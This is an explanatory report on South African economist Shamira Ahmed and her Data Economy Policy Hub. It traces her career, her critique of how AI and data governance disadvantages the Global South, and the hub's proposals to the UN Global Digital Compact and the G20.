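# Shamira Ahmed and the Data Economy Policy Hub in South Africa

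## Who is Shamira Ahmed, and why did she found the Data Economy Policy Hub?

Shamira Ahmed is a quantitative economist who founded and directs the Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB), a non-profit think tank in Johannesburg, South Africa. The hub researches and advises on data and artificial intelligence policy, focusing mostly on sub-Saharan Africa. Before founding it, Ahmed worked in market research, at South Africa's trade ministry and at Research ICT Africa, an institute that studies digital policy across the continent. She has published a good deal about the hub's purpose but very little about how it began.

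The data economy in the hub's name is economic activity that depends on collecting, sharing and using digital data. The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), a guide for the continent's governments, gives an example from Kenya, where payment records from the mobile money service M-Pesa became the basis of credit profiles for smallholder farmers, who typically cannot use formal banks. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, share and use such data, and for what purposes. AI governance is the equivalent for artificial intelligence, and DepHUB's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* includes norms and ethical guidelines in it, alongside laws, policies and institutions.

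Ahmed is mainly concerned with how these rules affect the Global South, broadly the lower-income and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. (She also uses the terms "Global Majority" and "Majority World".) She and the hub have taken proposals to two international venues. One is the G20, the forum of major economies, which receives policy proposals from a group of think tanks called Think20, or T20. Four Global South countries in a row held the G20 presidency as AI rose up its agenda, and Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab has helped to trace how they shaped global digital policy. The other venue is the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that United Nations member states adopted in September 2024. Its five objectives range from closing digital divides to strengthening the international governance of AI, according to *Advancing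 Quantum Safe Transitions*, the programme entry for a July 2026 session at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

### Career before the hub

Ahmed studied economics, econometrics and international trade at the University of Johannesburg. She then took a master's degree in international and development economics at the Australian National University, on an Australia Awards scholarship. Her early jobs were at Kantar, a large market research company, and at South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry, where she rose to assistant director. The ITU biography describes her government work as economic diplomacy, industrial development and international cooperation. Neither job has published dates, though she went directly from the department to her next post.

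That post is the first with a firm date. Research ICT Africa announced her appointment as senior researcher and economist on 7 February 2020, in *Welcoming Shamira Ahmed* (2020). She was to analyse markets, competition and pricing, and to lead research on online platforms, digital work, electronic trade and the taxation of digital goods. Artificial intelligence was not among her listed duties, but it appears in an undated profile from her time at the institute, which the German research institute IÖW published for a workshop. Her role therefore seems to have widened after she arrived.

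Africa Portal's contributor page *Shamira Ahmed* lists seven pieces from Research ICT Africa, dated August 2020 to December 2021. Most are about the economics of going digital, such as taxes on social media, digital labour, and women's access to digital finance during the pandemic. Two are about gender and AI. Ahmed wrote the first with Araba Sey in October 2020, and its title states its argument that an African perspective on gender and AI needs African data and research. The second, from June 2021, is her own study of AI in financial technology in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana.

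Her post as an associate at Krutham, a consultancy in Sandton, is harder to date. Krutham's *Shamira Ahmed*, an undated staff profile, lists senior economist at a think tank as a past job and does not mention DepHUB. This suggests that she joined Krutham after leaving Research ICT Africa and before the hub was public, or at least before it was her main occupation. However, the associate post could easily have overlapped with her work at either organisation.

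Ahmed was executive director of DepHUB by 2022, when the World Science Forum, an international meeting on science and policy, listed her under that title. She still held the position in July 2026. She was also a fellow at the European University Institute in Florence in 2024, and *Towards an Ecosystem Approach to Quantum Computing Ethics* (Ahmed, 2025) lists her affiliation as Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

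### The African Union Data Policy Framework

Nearly all of Ahmed's later biographies credit her with work on the African Union's data policy framework during her years at Research ICT Africa. According to King'ori, Quee and Dorwart's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, the union's Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2022, and the union released it that July. It is not legally binding on member states, but CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* treats it as an authoritative reference for governments.

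The case for it starts with the fact that many people can use the same dataset without using it up. Data also has little value until somebody processes it or combines it with other data, so restricting access to it wastes much of its potential. But a handful of global platforms are best placed to exploit data, and the rules they work under mostly come from rich countries. The African Union says African states have been "standard takers". It proposes that they harmonise their laws so that their small national markets form one large enough to attract investment and carry weight in international negotiations.

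In practice the union asks member states to:

- pass personal data protection laws, and set up independent, well-resourced authorities to enforce them
- ratify the Malabo Convention, the union's existing treaty on cybersecurity and personal data
- let data flow between African countries, subject to safeguards for human rights and security
- build an integrated national data system, with common standards that let public bodies, firms and researchers share data
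- make competition, sector and data regulators coordinate, since one platform may fall under all of them
- give people the right to take their data from one provider to another, which would let gig workers change platforms
- improve the underlying infrastructure, including broadband, electricity, digital identity and payment systems.

The union's drafters argued that individual rights over personal data would not produce fair outcomes on their own, and that governments also had to consider who gets access to data and who benefits from it. They covered industrial and public data as well as personal data, and accepted that countries would move at different speeds because their resources differ so much.

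There is disagreement about whether the African Union's data policy framework will matter. *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* finds that the framework adds little to data protection at any level, and predicts that states will ignore it as they ignored the Malabo Convention. The criticism is narrow, since data protection is only one of the framework's aims, but the comparison with Malabo is awkward because the framework recommends ratifying that convention. There has been some follow-up, with Research ICT Africa still linking the framework to data policy work in The Gambia in February 2026.

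It is unclear how much of the framework Ahmed wrote, but there is good evidence for her employer's role. According to *African Union Data Policy Framework*, Research ICT Africa's account of the project, the African Union Commission brought the institute in during 2021 to help a task team draft the policy, with support from the German development agency GIZ. Ahmed was a senior researcher there at the time and worked on similar subjects. The framework's reference list includes her study of AI in African financial technology and a 2020 paper on the digital economy that she wrote with seven colleagues for a forum of southern African parliaments.

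Her name is absent, however, from both the institute's account and the framework's acknowledgements. The acknowledgements thank more than two dozen people individually, none of them from Research ICT Africa, and credit the institute only as an organisation, so her absence is weak evidence about her role. She had "contributed significantly" to the framework, according to her biography in ITU's *Pioneering Responsible Global Governance for Quantum Technologies* (May 2024). By July 2026, she was "a key co-author", according to her biography. The first description fits the public information about the project. The second may also be accurate, but her biography is the only source for it. In either case, the framework was drafted during her time at Research ICT Africa and should not count as the hub's work.

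### What the hub is, and how its description has changed

ICEGOV, a conference series on digital government, gives the fullest short description of the hub in an undated entry, *Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB)*. DepHUB is a registered non-profit organisation in Johannesburg "with an African footprint". Its stated aim is to do rigorous public policy research and help formulate policies that use data and new technology for inclusive, sustainable development in sub-Saharan Africa. It offers market research, policy analysis, technical training and advice. This is a broad range for a think tank, and the market research and advice would suit a consultancy just as well, which is perhaps unsurprising given Ahmed's time at Kantar and Krutham.

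The earliest dated description, World Science Forum's *Ms Shamira Ahmed* from 2022, put more emphasis on economics. It listed the hub's specialisms as economic regulation and development policy for the digital economy, AI for sustainable development, "data justice" and research on digital development. In its 2023 submission to the UN, the hub focused on responsible AI, which it defines as AI that is fair, transparent, private, safe and explainable at every stage from development to use. D4D Hub, a European Union platform for digital cooperation, also emphasised responsible AI when it announced the Data Economy Policy Hub as chair of an advisory group in late 2023. The ICEGOV entry is almost identical to the D4D Hub text, except that it replaces "responsible AI" with "responsible innovation of frontier technologies". By 2026 the hub was co-organising a UN session on quantum-safe encryption.

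The Hub has kept its regional focus and its language of inclusive development throughout, while the technology it emphasises has changed roughly in line with the interests of international policy forums. An organisation this young might simply be following its founder's research, or it might be choosing topics that attract partners and audiences. The descriptions do not show which explanation is right.

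The hub's best-known claim about itself has also changed. In 2022 Ahmed called it the first public-interest, non-profit think tank founded by a black woman in South Africa that specialised in the fields just listed. In the 2023 submission it became "the first independent think-tank founded by an indigenous African woman in South Africa", a much larger claim because it is not limited by subject. In Internet Society's *2023 Mid Career Fellows*, written in the first person, Ahmed again limited the claim to data economy policy, sustainable digital development and responsible AI governance, but the broad form has since become standard. A later variant, in LAS Art Foundation's *Shamira Ahmed*, omits the word "African" before "woman" but keeps "Indigenous".

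All of these are self-descriptions, or biographies that partners and event hosts printed, and none cites a survey of South African think tanks. Checking the broad version would require finding out who founded each think tank and when, and defining "independent" and "indigenous", which the biographies don't do. The 2022 version seems more likely to be true because there are far fewer possible counterexamples.

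### When and why she founded it

None of these descriptions gives a founding date. The hub seems likely to have started in late 2021 or 2022, because Ahmed's last listed publication with Research ICT Africa is from 8 December 2021 and the hub had an executive director in 2022. The evidence that it started no earlier than late 2021 is weak, since she could have set it up while still employed elsewhere, and papers sometimes come out after their authors have left. Other early traces, both from 2023, are the UN submission, which drew on online discussions in February and March, and a 9 May entry in Partnership on AI's list of South African organisations.

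Ahmed does not explain in her biographies why she founded the hub, either. She comes closest in an interview after *Shaping the Future of AI Policy*, a September 2024 forum in New York held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, researchers and civil society together on AI policy. There she described the hub's work as research and advocacy to keep policies for AI and other data-based systems from perpetuating "historical power imbalances". This describes the hub's purpose, but she did not say what had prompted her to start an organisation or why an existing one would not do.

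Her earlier work suggests a reason, though this is inference. At Research ICT Africa she studied how digital technology affected African workers, taxpayers and women. The framework that her employer helped to draft attributed much of the trouble to rules that African states had little part in writing. If she accepted that diagnosis, she might well have wanted a platform for arguing about the rules. The hub's submission to the UN makes a similar complaint, that many low and middle income countries negotiate from a position of weakness. The prominence of the "first" claim would also fit, since it emphasizes who is making the argument.

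Ahmed may also have had a more practical reason for founding the hub. International bodies often deal with organisations, and a think tank gives its founder standing that a freelance economist lacks. The new chairs that D4D Hub announced in 2023 were all organisations with named representatives, including DepHUB, which Ahmed represented. Her later biographies list Ahmed herself as the chair. The hub is hard to distinguish from its founder elsewhere too, and she is the only person any of these profiles names in connection with it.

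The partners' profiles give no staff numbers, budget, funders or full list of publications. Some of this may well be on the hub's own website, so its absence from the profiles doesn't suggest that the hub withholds it. The 2023 submission shows that the hub held open online discussions with people from several sectors across Africa. It credits "various contributors" without naming them, and three people from other bodies, including an African Union panel on emerging technologies, signed it. A small organisation could do all of this without much money or a permanent research staff, and on the present evidence DepHUB is probably small.

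## Why does Ahmed say AI governance fails the Global South?

Ahmed thinks the rules for AI tend to keep poorer countries behind because they come from the same unequal international system that produces AI. She made the argument most concisely in an interview with Partnership on AI after its September 2024 forum. The interview contains no figures. She develops several steps of the argument further in a 2023 policy brief and a 2024 essay.

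### From biased systems to unequal rules

Ahmed thinks the public's main misconception about AI is that it is neutral and objective. In *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (2024), an essay about outsiders who cast themselves as rescuers of non-Western communities, she argues that developers bring their own values and assumptions to a design. If most of them share one cultural or social background, their systems will favour the data and goals that suit people like them. This can worsen discrimination by race, gender or income, both within and between countries.

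In the essay, Ahmed describes a "colonial supply chain of AI", in which Western companies profit from insecure, low-paid work in poorer countries while the stable, well-paid jobs stay in the West. In the interview, she says the chain also extracts natural resources, and that this extraction reduces a country's ability to adopt AI for itself. The large gains therefore go to countries that already have what she calls "enablers and endowments", chiefly infrastructure and capital.

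Those countries also dominate the forums that write the rules. Other governments then copy Western laws as "golden standards", though a law designed for the European Union may not suit a state with different institutions or priorities. Ahmed gives the example of privacy, which cultures view differently. Countries that import both the technology and the rules continue to depend on foreign expertise, and the gap persists.

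It is easier to document how concentrated AI is than to establish why. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) puts Africa's share of global data centre capacity at less than 1%. Okolo and Raji also report that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, so the leading patent holder is not a Western country. Ahmed's account of colonial extraction may explain much of Africa's position, but it does not explain China's, and she doesn't try to separate the effects of extraction from those of market size or state investment.

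She also applies the argument inside South Africa. In the essay she says that members of a privileged minority, with generous donor funding, present themselves abroad as the "voices of African people" and have little reason to challenge a system that benefits them. This is hard to check because she names no person or organisation and gives no funding data. But her complaint is about more than rich and poor countries, so adding African speakers to a panel would not satisfy her.

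### The four challenges in the 2023 brief

Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023), in *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, turned this outlook into a diagnosis for the T20. Dio Herdiawan Tobing worked at the World Benchmarking Alliance and Mohammed Soliman at the Middle East Institute. They and Ahmed identified four challenges:

- competition between China, the European Union and the United States
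- exclusion of the Global South from rule-making
- policies that treat connected problems separately
- uneven effects of AI across regions.

On competition, they argue that common technical standards used to help technology and knowledge spread, even though the policies behind them often suited poorer countries badly. The three powers now use infrastructure, standards and regulation to extend their influence abroad, and other countries face a patchwork of rules that ignores their development needs. This objection to fragmentation is an argument for more uniform rules, which is slightly at odds with Ahmed's complaint about imported Western ones. The two are compatible if the aim is a common set of rules that all regions help to write and can adapt locally. The co-authors concede that deciding where to agree and where to differ is a "fundamental difficulty".

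Ahmed and her co-authors argue that Global South experts have little influence in existing initiatives, and that many of those initiatives have little power anyway. They note that the UN cannot enforce its positions, that the OECD's limited membership consists mostly of developed economies, and that Partnership on AI relies on voluntary commitments. Including more Global South experts would not be enough if these bodies remained this weak.

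Later evidence mostly supports their claim about influence. According to Okolo and Raji, by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international agreement on AI governance, although five Latin American countries had helped to negotiate it. Panellists at a 2025 session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where Ahmed also spoke, named visas, funding and language as practical obstacles to taking part.

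Participation has widened since the brief, however. Rwanda hosted a continental AI summit in April 2025 that drew more than 2,000 delegates, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration. India's February 2026 summit was the first in the main global series held in the Global South, as South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) notes. More than 100 countries took part and 88 signed the final declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026).

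Attendance and signatures are weak measures of influence, since a government can sign a text that others drafted. A government can also lose access, as South Africa did when the United States excluded it from the G20 while holding the group's presidency in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*. The exclusion supports Ahmed's view of international forums, but it makes a brief that asks the G20 to lead the reform harder to defend.

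Ahmed and colleagues treat data governance as a component of AI governance because AI systems depend on machine-readable data, and the quality and integrity of that data affect what the systems produce. A regulator who examines only the finished system will miss problems that began when somebody collected the data or left people out of it. DepHUB told the UN in 2023 that gaps and bias in datasets affect who benefits from decisions based on them.

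In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Developers had paid little attention to the languages concerned. A privacy law alone would not prevent such an error. About 38 African countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing, but Okolo and Raji consider these laws insufficient for regulating AI.

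Ahmed and her co-authors argue that countries with the most innovators, shareholders and investors will typically gain most from AI, which will widen the gap between economies that rely on capital and those that rely on labour and natural resources. They also expect poorer countries to be more vulnerable to AI's harms, partly because of historical marginalisation. According to Orembo, the UN panel also found that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and attributed this to structural vulnerability, limited domestic infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology.

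### The remedies in the interview

Ahmed told Partnership on AI that international agreements would help only with political will and reform of the forums that produce them. She wants Majority World countries to have an equal voice in those forums, and she wants agreements to lead to practical measures with deadlines. She also wants investment in digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and access to digital public goods (open software, data, AI models, standards and content). Training local people and supporting local innovation would let countries develop their own solutions.

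Ahmed's other main criticism is of development aid. She objects to programmes that donors design around short-term projects, and to tied aid, which obliges recipients to buy from the donor country. She believes these create dependency and leave markets to a few suppliers. She wants donors to plan long-term investments in infrastructure, education and governance with local people instead. Ahmed has some inside knowledge of development aid from chairing the D4D Hub's advisory group. In her February 2024 statement for the group (D4D Hub, 2024), she asked for aid projects to use existing local expertise, but did not criticise donors as she did elsewhere.

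These aims are sensible but hard to evaluate as a programme, because Ahmed does not say in the interview what they would cost, which should come first, or why powerful countries would accept an equal voice for everyone else. Relying on donors for public infrastructure is also a practical problem if, as she says in the essay, many of the organisations funding it retain a colonial culture. Long-term funding with local control would ease that problem, but donors would have to agree to give up some control.

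### Where safety fits

Safety appears in Ahmed's work mainly as one part of responsible AI, alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. In one sentence of its 2023 submission to the UN, DepHUB warned that AI could worsen both existing inequalities and existential risk without guardrails and measures to reduce the danger. The submission has much more about skills, bias, funding and participation, and does not explain how an existential catastrophe might happen.

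Ahmed focuses on existential risk in one later text, *Governing Global Existential AI Risks*, a 2024 brief for the T20 written with the ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger. They claim that the potential dangers of "data-based systems", their preferred term for AI, surpass those of nuclear weapons, and they propose a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. When they describe a future without such action, though, they list growing inequality and poverty, environmental damage, human rights violations, political manipulation, disinformation and threats to children's mental health. They reserve the word "existential" for the effects of cyberattacks and military uses of AI on world peace.

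Most of these harms are serious but not comparable to nuclear war, so the brief's headline claim is much stronger than the scenarios behind it. The scenario titled "DS Governs Humans" describes the harms just listed, not AI systems escaping human control. Neither the brief nor the submission contains a position on technical alignment, the work of making an AI system's objectives reliably match what people intend, and the word "guardrails" does not imply one.

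Other African researchers share a similar emphasis. Orembo distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use a system. A credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers is a deployment risk. Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but points out that a model could pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country whose languages and institutions the testers had ignored. This is a more precise version of Ahmed's concern, and safety researchers can test it.

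*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of risks. It reports concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. That has begun to change. The University of Cape Town launched an African hub for AI safety, peace and security in October 2025 (ITWeb, *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates*, 2025), and Kenya takes part in the international network of safety institutes.

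### Are the main barriers international?

Ahmed's most disputable claim in the interview is that the main obstacles to using AI in Africa and other Global Majority countries come from "international institutions and value chains". The evidence that these countries are excluded from rule-making doesn't settle this, because a country could have little say over global rules and still be held back mainly by poor schools or unreliable electricity.

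In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked students and staff in Ghana, Namibia, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia about the obstacles they faced. They received 156 responses, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. About half said fees, certification or materials made AI courses difficult to afford. Nearly half did not know about available programmes or events, and more than a third cited poor or expensive internet. Only a few reported explicit exclusion or discrimination.

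These answers point to domestic limits, but the survey is not a strong test of Ahmed's claim. Of the responses, 57.8% came from Ghana, and the researchers recruited through university networks and asked about AI education rather than adoption by firms or governments. Respondents were also likely to name the obstacles they could see. A student, for example, knows the price of a course but probably not how much global markets or past extraction have contributed to it.

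Most respondents (69%) were unsure whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, while 17% said it did not and 14% said it did. Yet four of the five countries, with about 84% of the responses, are on Okolo and Raji's July 2025 list of African states with AI strategies or draft policies. Some of these were only drafts, so a "no" was not necessarily wrong. Even so, it is hard to blame international institutions when governments don't tell their own universities what they are planning.

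Okolo and Raji's wider figures show how severe the domestic limits are. An estimated 70% of children in low and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Internet use is 37% in Africa against 67% worldwide, and many universities lack computing power, current curricula and specialist teachers. These problems also have international causes, since wealthy companies elsewhere hire away the specialists that poorer countries do train.

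Ahmed could reply that extraction caused the domestic limits. There may be considerable truth in this, but it makes her claim very hard to test, because almost any local weakness then counts as evidence of an international cause. The cause also matters less than it seems for deciding what to do, since her own remedies include spending on education, infrastructure and governance, which would be necessary whatever had caused the shortages.

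Ahmed took a more balanced position in the 2023 brief, where she and her colleagues wrote that strong national innovation systems "require effective domestic governance", with coordination between universities, industry and government, and that most of the Global South would also need international cooperation to catch up. That position fits the evidence better than the one in the interview. African countries face much the same international order, but only about 13 had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, which suggests that national choices and capacity make some difference.

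The interview also leaves out harm that African governments themselves may do. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda, where police said the technology had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Foreign companies may supply such systems, but preventing abuse depends heavily on domestic courts and regulators.

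## Which international institutions has the hub proposed?

DepHUB and Ahmed made two main proposals for international AI governance in 2023. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, the hub called for a new world institution covering data and AI. In June, Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman asked the G20 in their T20 brief for a coordinating committee for the governance of artificial intelligence and data (CCGAID). Ahmed gave DepHUB as her affiliation, but her co-authors came from other organisations, so the committee is not strictly the hub's proposal.

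### The submission to the Global Digital Compact

DepHUB prepared its submission through open online discussions between 22 February and 9 March 2023. It wanted the discussions to bring "collective African voices" into the global debate, but about two weeks was a short time for that, and the hub doesn't report how many people took part or where they disagreed. Three people signed the submission: Maha Jouini for the African Center for AI and Digital Technology in Nouakchott, Angella Ndaka for the Centre for African Epistemic Justice in Nairobi, and Michael Zimba for the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. Zimba's signature doesn't mean that the union's member states endorsed the submission.

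The hub recommended four principles:

- collaborative governance across borders, with formal help for countries that negotiate from a weak position
- sustainable digital development, which includes the environmental cost of computing
- "just public data value creation", together with data protection and privacy
- human-centred ethics that allow for differences between cultures.

"Just public data value creation" starts from the idea that data has value only when it is used, and that gaps and bias in the data limit who benefits. The hub therefore wants people to collect and share good-quality data for public benefit, while protecting privacy and reducing existing inequalities. For example, a health ministry might use mobile phone records to decide where to build clinics. People without phones don't appear in the records, so the clinics may go to places that are already better off. Under the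 hub's principle, the ministry would have to find out who was missing before relying on the records.

This principle is in some tension with the hub's demand that digital public goods, including data, have "no barriers to entry". Foreign companies could use open African data too, and they are usually better equipped than local firms to profit from it. The hub does not propose licence terms or payments that would keep more of the benefit in the country that supplied the data.

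The hub also asked UN member states to take five actions:

- create a World Data and RAI Governance Institution (RAI stands for responsible AI)
- create a Global RAI Governance Inclusive Framework
- support responsible AI for sustainable development, including investment in green digital infrastructure
- promote open-source innovation and digital public goods, such as shared climate data
- develop ways to finance all this.

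The institution would be a "representative multilateral structure" that reflects the world's present balance. It would respond to threats from new technologies, growing wealth gaps, disruption by non-state actors and competition between states. The hub does not specify its members, voting rules or legal powers, or how it would relate to existing UN agencies. "Representative" could mean one vote per state, votes weighted by population or a fixed number of seats per region, and each would give African countries a very different amount of power.

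The inclusive framework is closer to a working proposal. Governments, standards bodies and companies would use it to agree on norms, technical standards and legal frameworks. Countries that signed up could adapt the agreed practices to their circumstances, with funding and training to help.

The hub suggests that the new institution develop crowdfunding, micropayments and payments for ecosystem services (paying people to maintain natural assets such as forests) as sources of funding. It also lists grants, loans, venture capital and public-private partnerships, but gives no sums and names no contributors. Crowdfunding seems a poor fit for a permanent institution, which needs a predictable income, and venture capital is more likely to reach companies with something to sell than regulators who need training. Grants seem the most realistic option, though they would bring back the dependence on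 donors that Ahmed criticises elsewhere.

### The G20 committee

*Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 brief by Thorsten Jelinek, Danil Kerimi and Wendell Wallach for Saudi Arabia's T20, had already proposed a permanent G20 committee with its own charter. It would bring together heads of government and important non-state representatives. The committee would connect existing bodies, monitor risks, and look for gaps and conflicts between other bodies' rules, but it would not issue new rules or have direct enforcement authority. Civil society and countries outside the G20 would contribute through a formal consultation with a separate secretariat.

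Ahmed and colleagues credit this proposal in an endnote. They added data to the committee's name and, more importantly, gave the Global South more than a consultative role. They want people from the Global South to be present when the G20 creates the committee and when it drafts technical standards, regulations and plans for implementing them. The committee would also include regional organisations such as the African Union Commission, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether any of these organisations would have a vote.

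A Global South Working Group inside the committee would bring in governments, researchers, companies and civil society. It would run training programmes, give technical assistance, fund research partnerships and offer scholarships to researchers and policymakers. The group is the main means of carrying out what the co-authors call a decolonial-informed approach, the idea that rule-making should correct inherited imbalances of power and use Global South expertise. They offer no test of whether a committee has achieved this and no rule for choosing the group's members. The choice of members matters because Ahmed later complained about privileged South Africans who present themselves abroad as the voice of Africans.

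The co-authors propose a separate Global AI Knowledge Hub to share research, good practice and policy recommendations. They propose it because cultures disagree about what "fairness" and "security" mean, and because they want both experts and citizens to help turn ethical concerns into rules. A shared platform could make these disagreements easier to understand, but somebody would still have to decide which view goes into a standard.

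The committee would coordinate policy on AI, data, digitalisation and science. It would work with the World Bank, the OECD and the UN to avoid duplicating their efforts, and would promote technology transfer to the Global South. It would also help pay for implementing agreed standards and improving digital infrastructure, although the co-authors give no budget. They describe "just data value creation" as an existing initiative to learn from, but the only source they cite for it is an essay Ahmed had published the month before.

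### How the two designs differ

The hub's institution would start from the UN's near-universal membership, while the CCGAID would start from the G20, which at the time comprised 19 states and the European Union. South Africa was the only African state among them. The co-authors knew this and wanted the committee to reach beyond the G20's members, but those members would still decide whether to create it and on what terms.

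For example, Ghana's data protection regulator might want a technical standard for speech recognition to require tests in African languages. Under the hub's design, Ghana would join the inclusive framework, and the regulator could argue its case directly to other governments, companies and standards bodies. It might also receive money to hire or train specialists. If the others refused, Ghana could still require the tests at home, since the framework would let countries adapt what they had agreed.

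Under the G20 design, Ghana would have no seat of its own. The regulator would take its request to the Global South Working Group or the African Union Commission, which would raise it in the committee. This route is longer, but it reaches the governments of the countries where the largest AI companies are based. Neither proposal explains how an agreement would bind the bodies that write technical standards.

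The regulator would also need enough expertise to argue about the details. Song Haitao, a Shanghai researcher on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that Global South countries generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting (Wang and Chen 2026, *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System*, Xinhua, in Chinese). Both designs include training, which might well help a small regulator more than a seat would.

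### Could the G20 have done it?

Ahmed and her co-authors acknowledge that the G20 has limited ability to enforce policies across its members. They blame China, the European Union and the United States for the fragmented rules, and CAIDP's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence* lists all three as G20 members. Jelinek and colleagues had warned that the committee would need consensus among G20 members, so any of the three could block it.

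They reply that the G20 has produced consensus before, despite tensions. They cite two precedents in a footnote: the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation, and the OECD/G20 project on base erosion and profit shifting, which aims to stop multinational companies from moving profits to low-tax countries. These are reasonable examples of international bodies influencing national rules without the power to impose them. However, the co-authors don't explain why AI would follow the same pattern. Governments had a common interest in avoiding another financial crisis and in collecting more tax, whereas the three powers see AI as a contest each wants to win.

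The tax precedent has also weakened. South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025 pursued a global minimum corporate tax, an idea from the same project. Peter Fabricius of the Institute for Security Studies, writing in allAfrica (2026), reports that the United States boycotted that presidency and dropped almost all of its development agenda after taking over. South Africa had chaired 25 high-level ministerial meetings, while the American programme has four. The United States has excluded South Africa from G20 meetings, including the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

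A permanent committee might have survived a change of presidency better than an annual agenda, but the G20 seems very unlikely to create one now. The co-authors left out the part of the earlier proposal that would have been easiest to try, a voluntary forum that required no institutional change. Jelinek and colleagues had suggested starting with this forum because they expected rivalry between large powers and resistance to reform within the G20.

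The CCGAID would also use regional organisations to represent countries without seats, and the African Union's experience in the G20 is a partial test of this approach. The union joined later in 2023, and South Africa's exclusion has left it as the continent's only representative. Fabricius found that the union had put up little resistance to the loss of Africa's priorities. It held a retreat in April 2026 to prepare a roadmap for its participation, but does not seem to have published the result. Having the African Union represent the continent is clearly better than having nobody, but it would not guarantee that Ghana's regulator was heard.

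### What the UN did

In the *Global Digital Compact*, UN member states committed to two smaller bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, rather than creating a world institution for data and AI.

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Neither deals with military AI. The hub had requested formal financial assistance, but support for developing countries' travel depends on voluntary contributions.

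The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a blog post by three legal scholars. They describe it as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, which makes it the closest match for the hub's inclusive framework. The two are similar mostly in who may attend, because the hub wanted participants to define standards and legal frameworks together, while the dialogue is a place to discuss them.

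Participants also disagreed on basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. This is a problem for the hub, which wanted a global consensus based on human rights and driven by broader participation from poorer countries. The legal scholars thought commitments were most likely on access to AI technology, where the hub and the bloc would probably agree.

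Tombe and Kilungu (2026) write in *Priorities for Africa* that eight of the panel's 40 members are African. That fifth of the seats is somewhat below Africa's share of UN member states but far above its share of the AI industry. They add that the UN has not built the mechanisms for knowledge exchange and technology transfer that its members promised. They argue that global governance would not be enough for Africa in any case, because the harms occur locally and national institutions have to deal with them.

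Several smaller parts of the Compact resemble the hub's requests:

- **Standards.** Member states called on standards bodies to cooperate on compatible AI standards. They did not promise developing countries a role in writing them.
- **Data.** They requested a UN working group on data governance, whose subjects may include how to share the benefits of data. This comes closest to "just public data value creation".
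- **Finance.** They asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, taking into account an advisory body's recommendation of a global fund.
- **Digital public goods.** They committed to developing such goods and to increasing investment in them.

The UN route has one clear advantage over the G20 route, which is that it could proceed despite US opposition. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly still approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A similar objection in the G20 could have stopped the CCGAID altogether. However, the panel and the dialogue have little power, and a stronger institution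 would probably have attracted more opposition.

### What the G20 did

South Africa's G20 presidency set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. In the *Chair's Statement* (2025), issued in Cape Town on 30 September, the task force called data governance "an imperative" for responsible AI, which is very close to the view of Ahmed and her co-authors. It also affirmed that each jurisdiction may regulate AI for itself, within international law.

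Two of its initiatives overlap with the technical assistance and policy guidance that the co-authors wanted from the CCGAID. The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, intended to widen access to computing power, training and representative datasets. The Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which UNESCO runs, helps governments design AI policies. Neither initiative gives African countries a part in drafting international rules.

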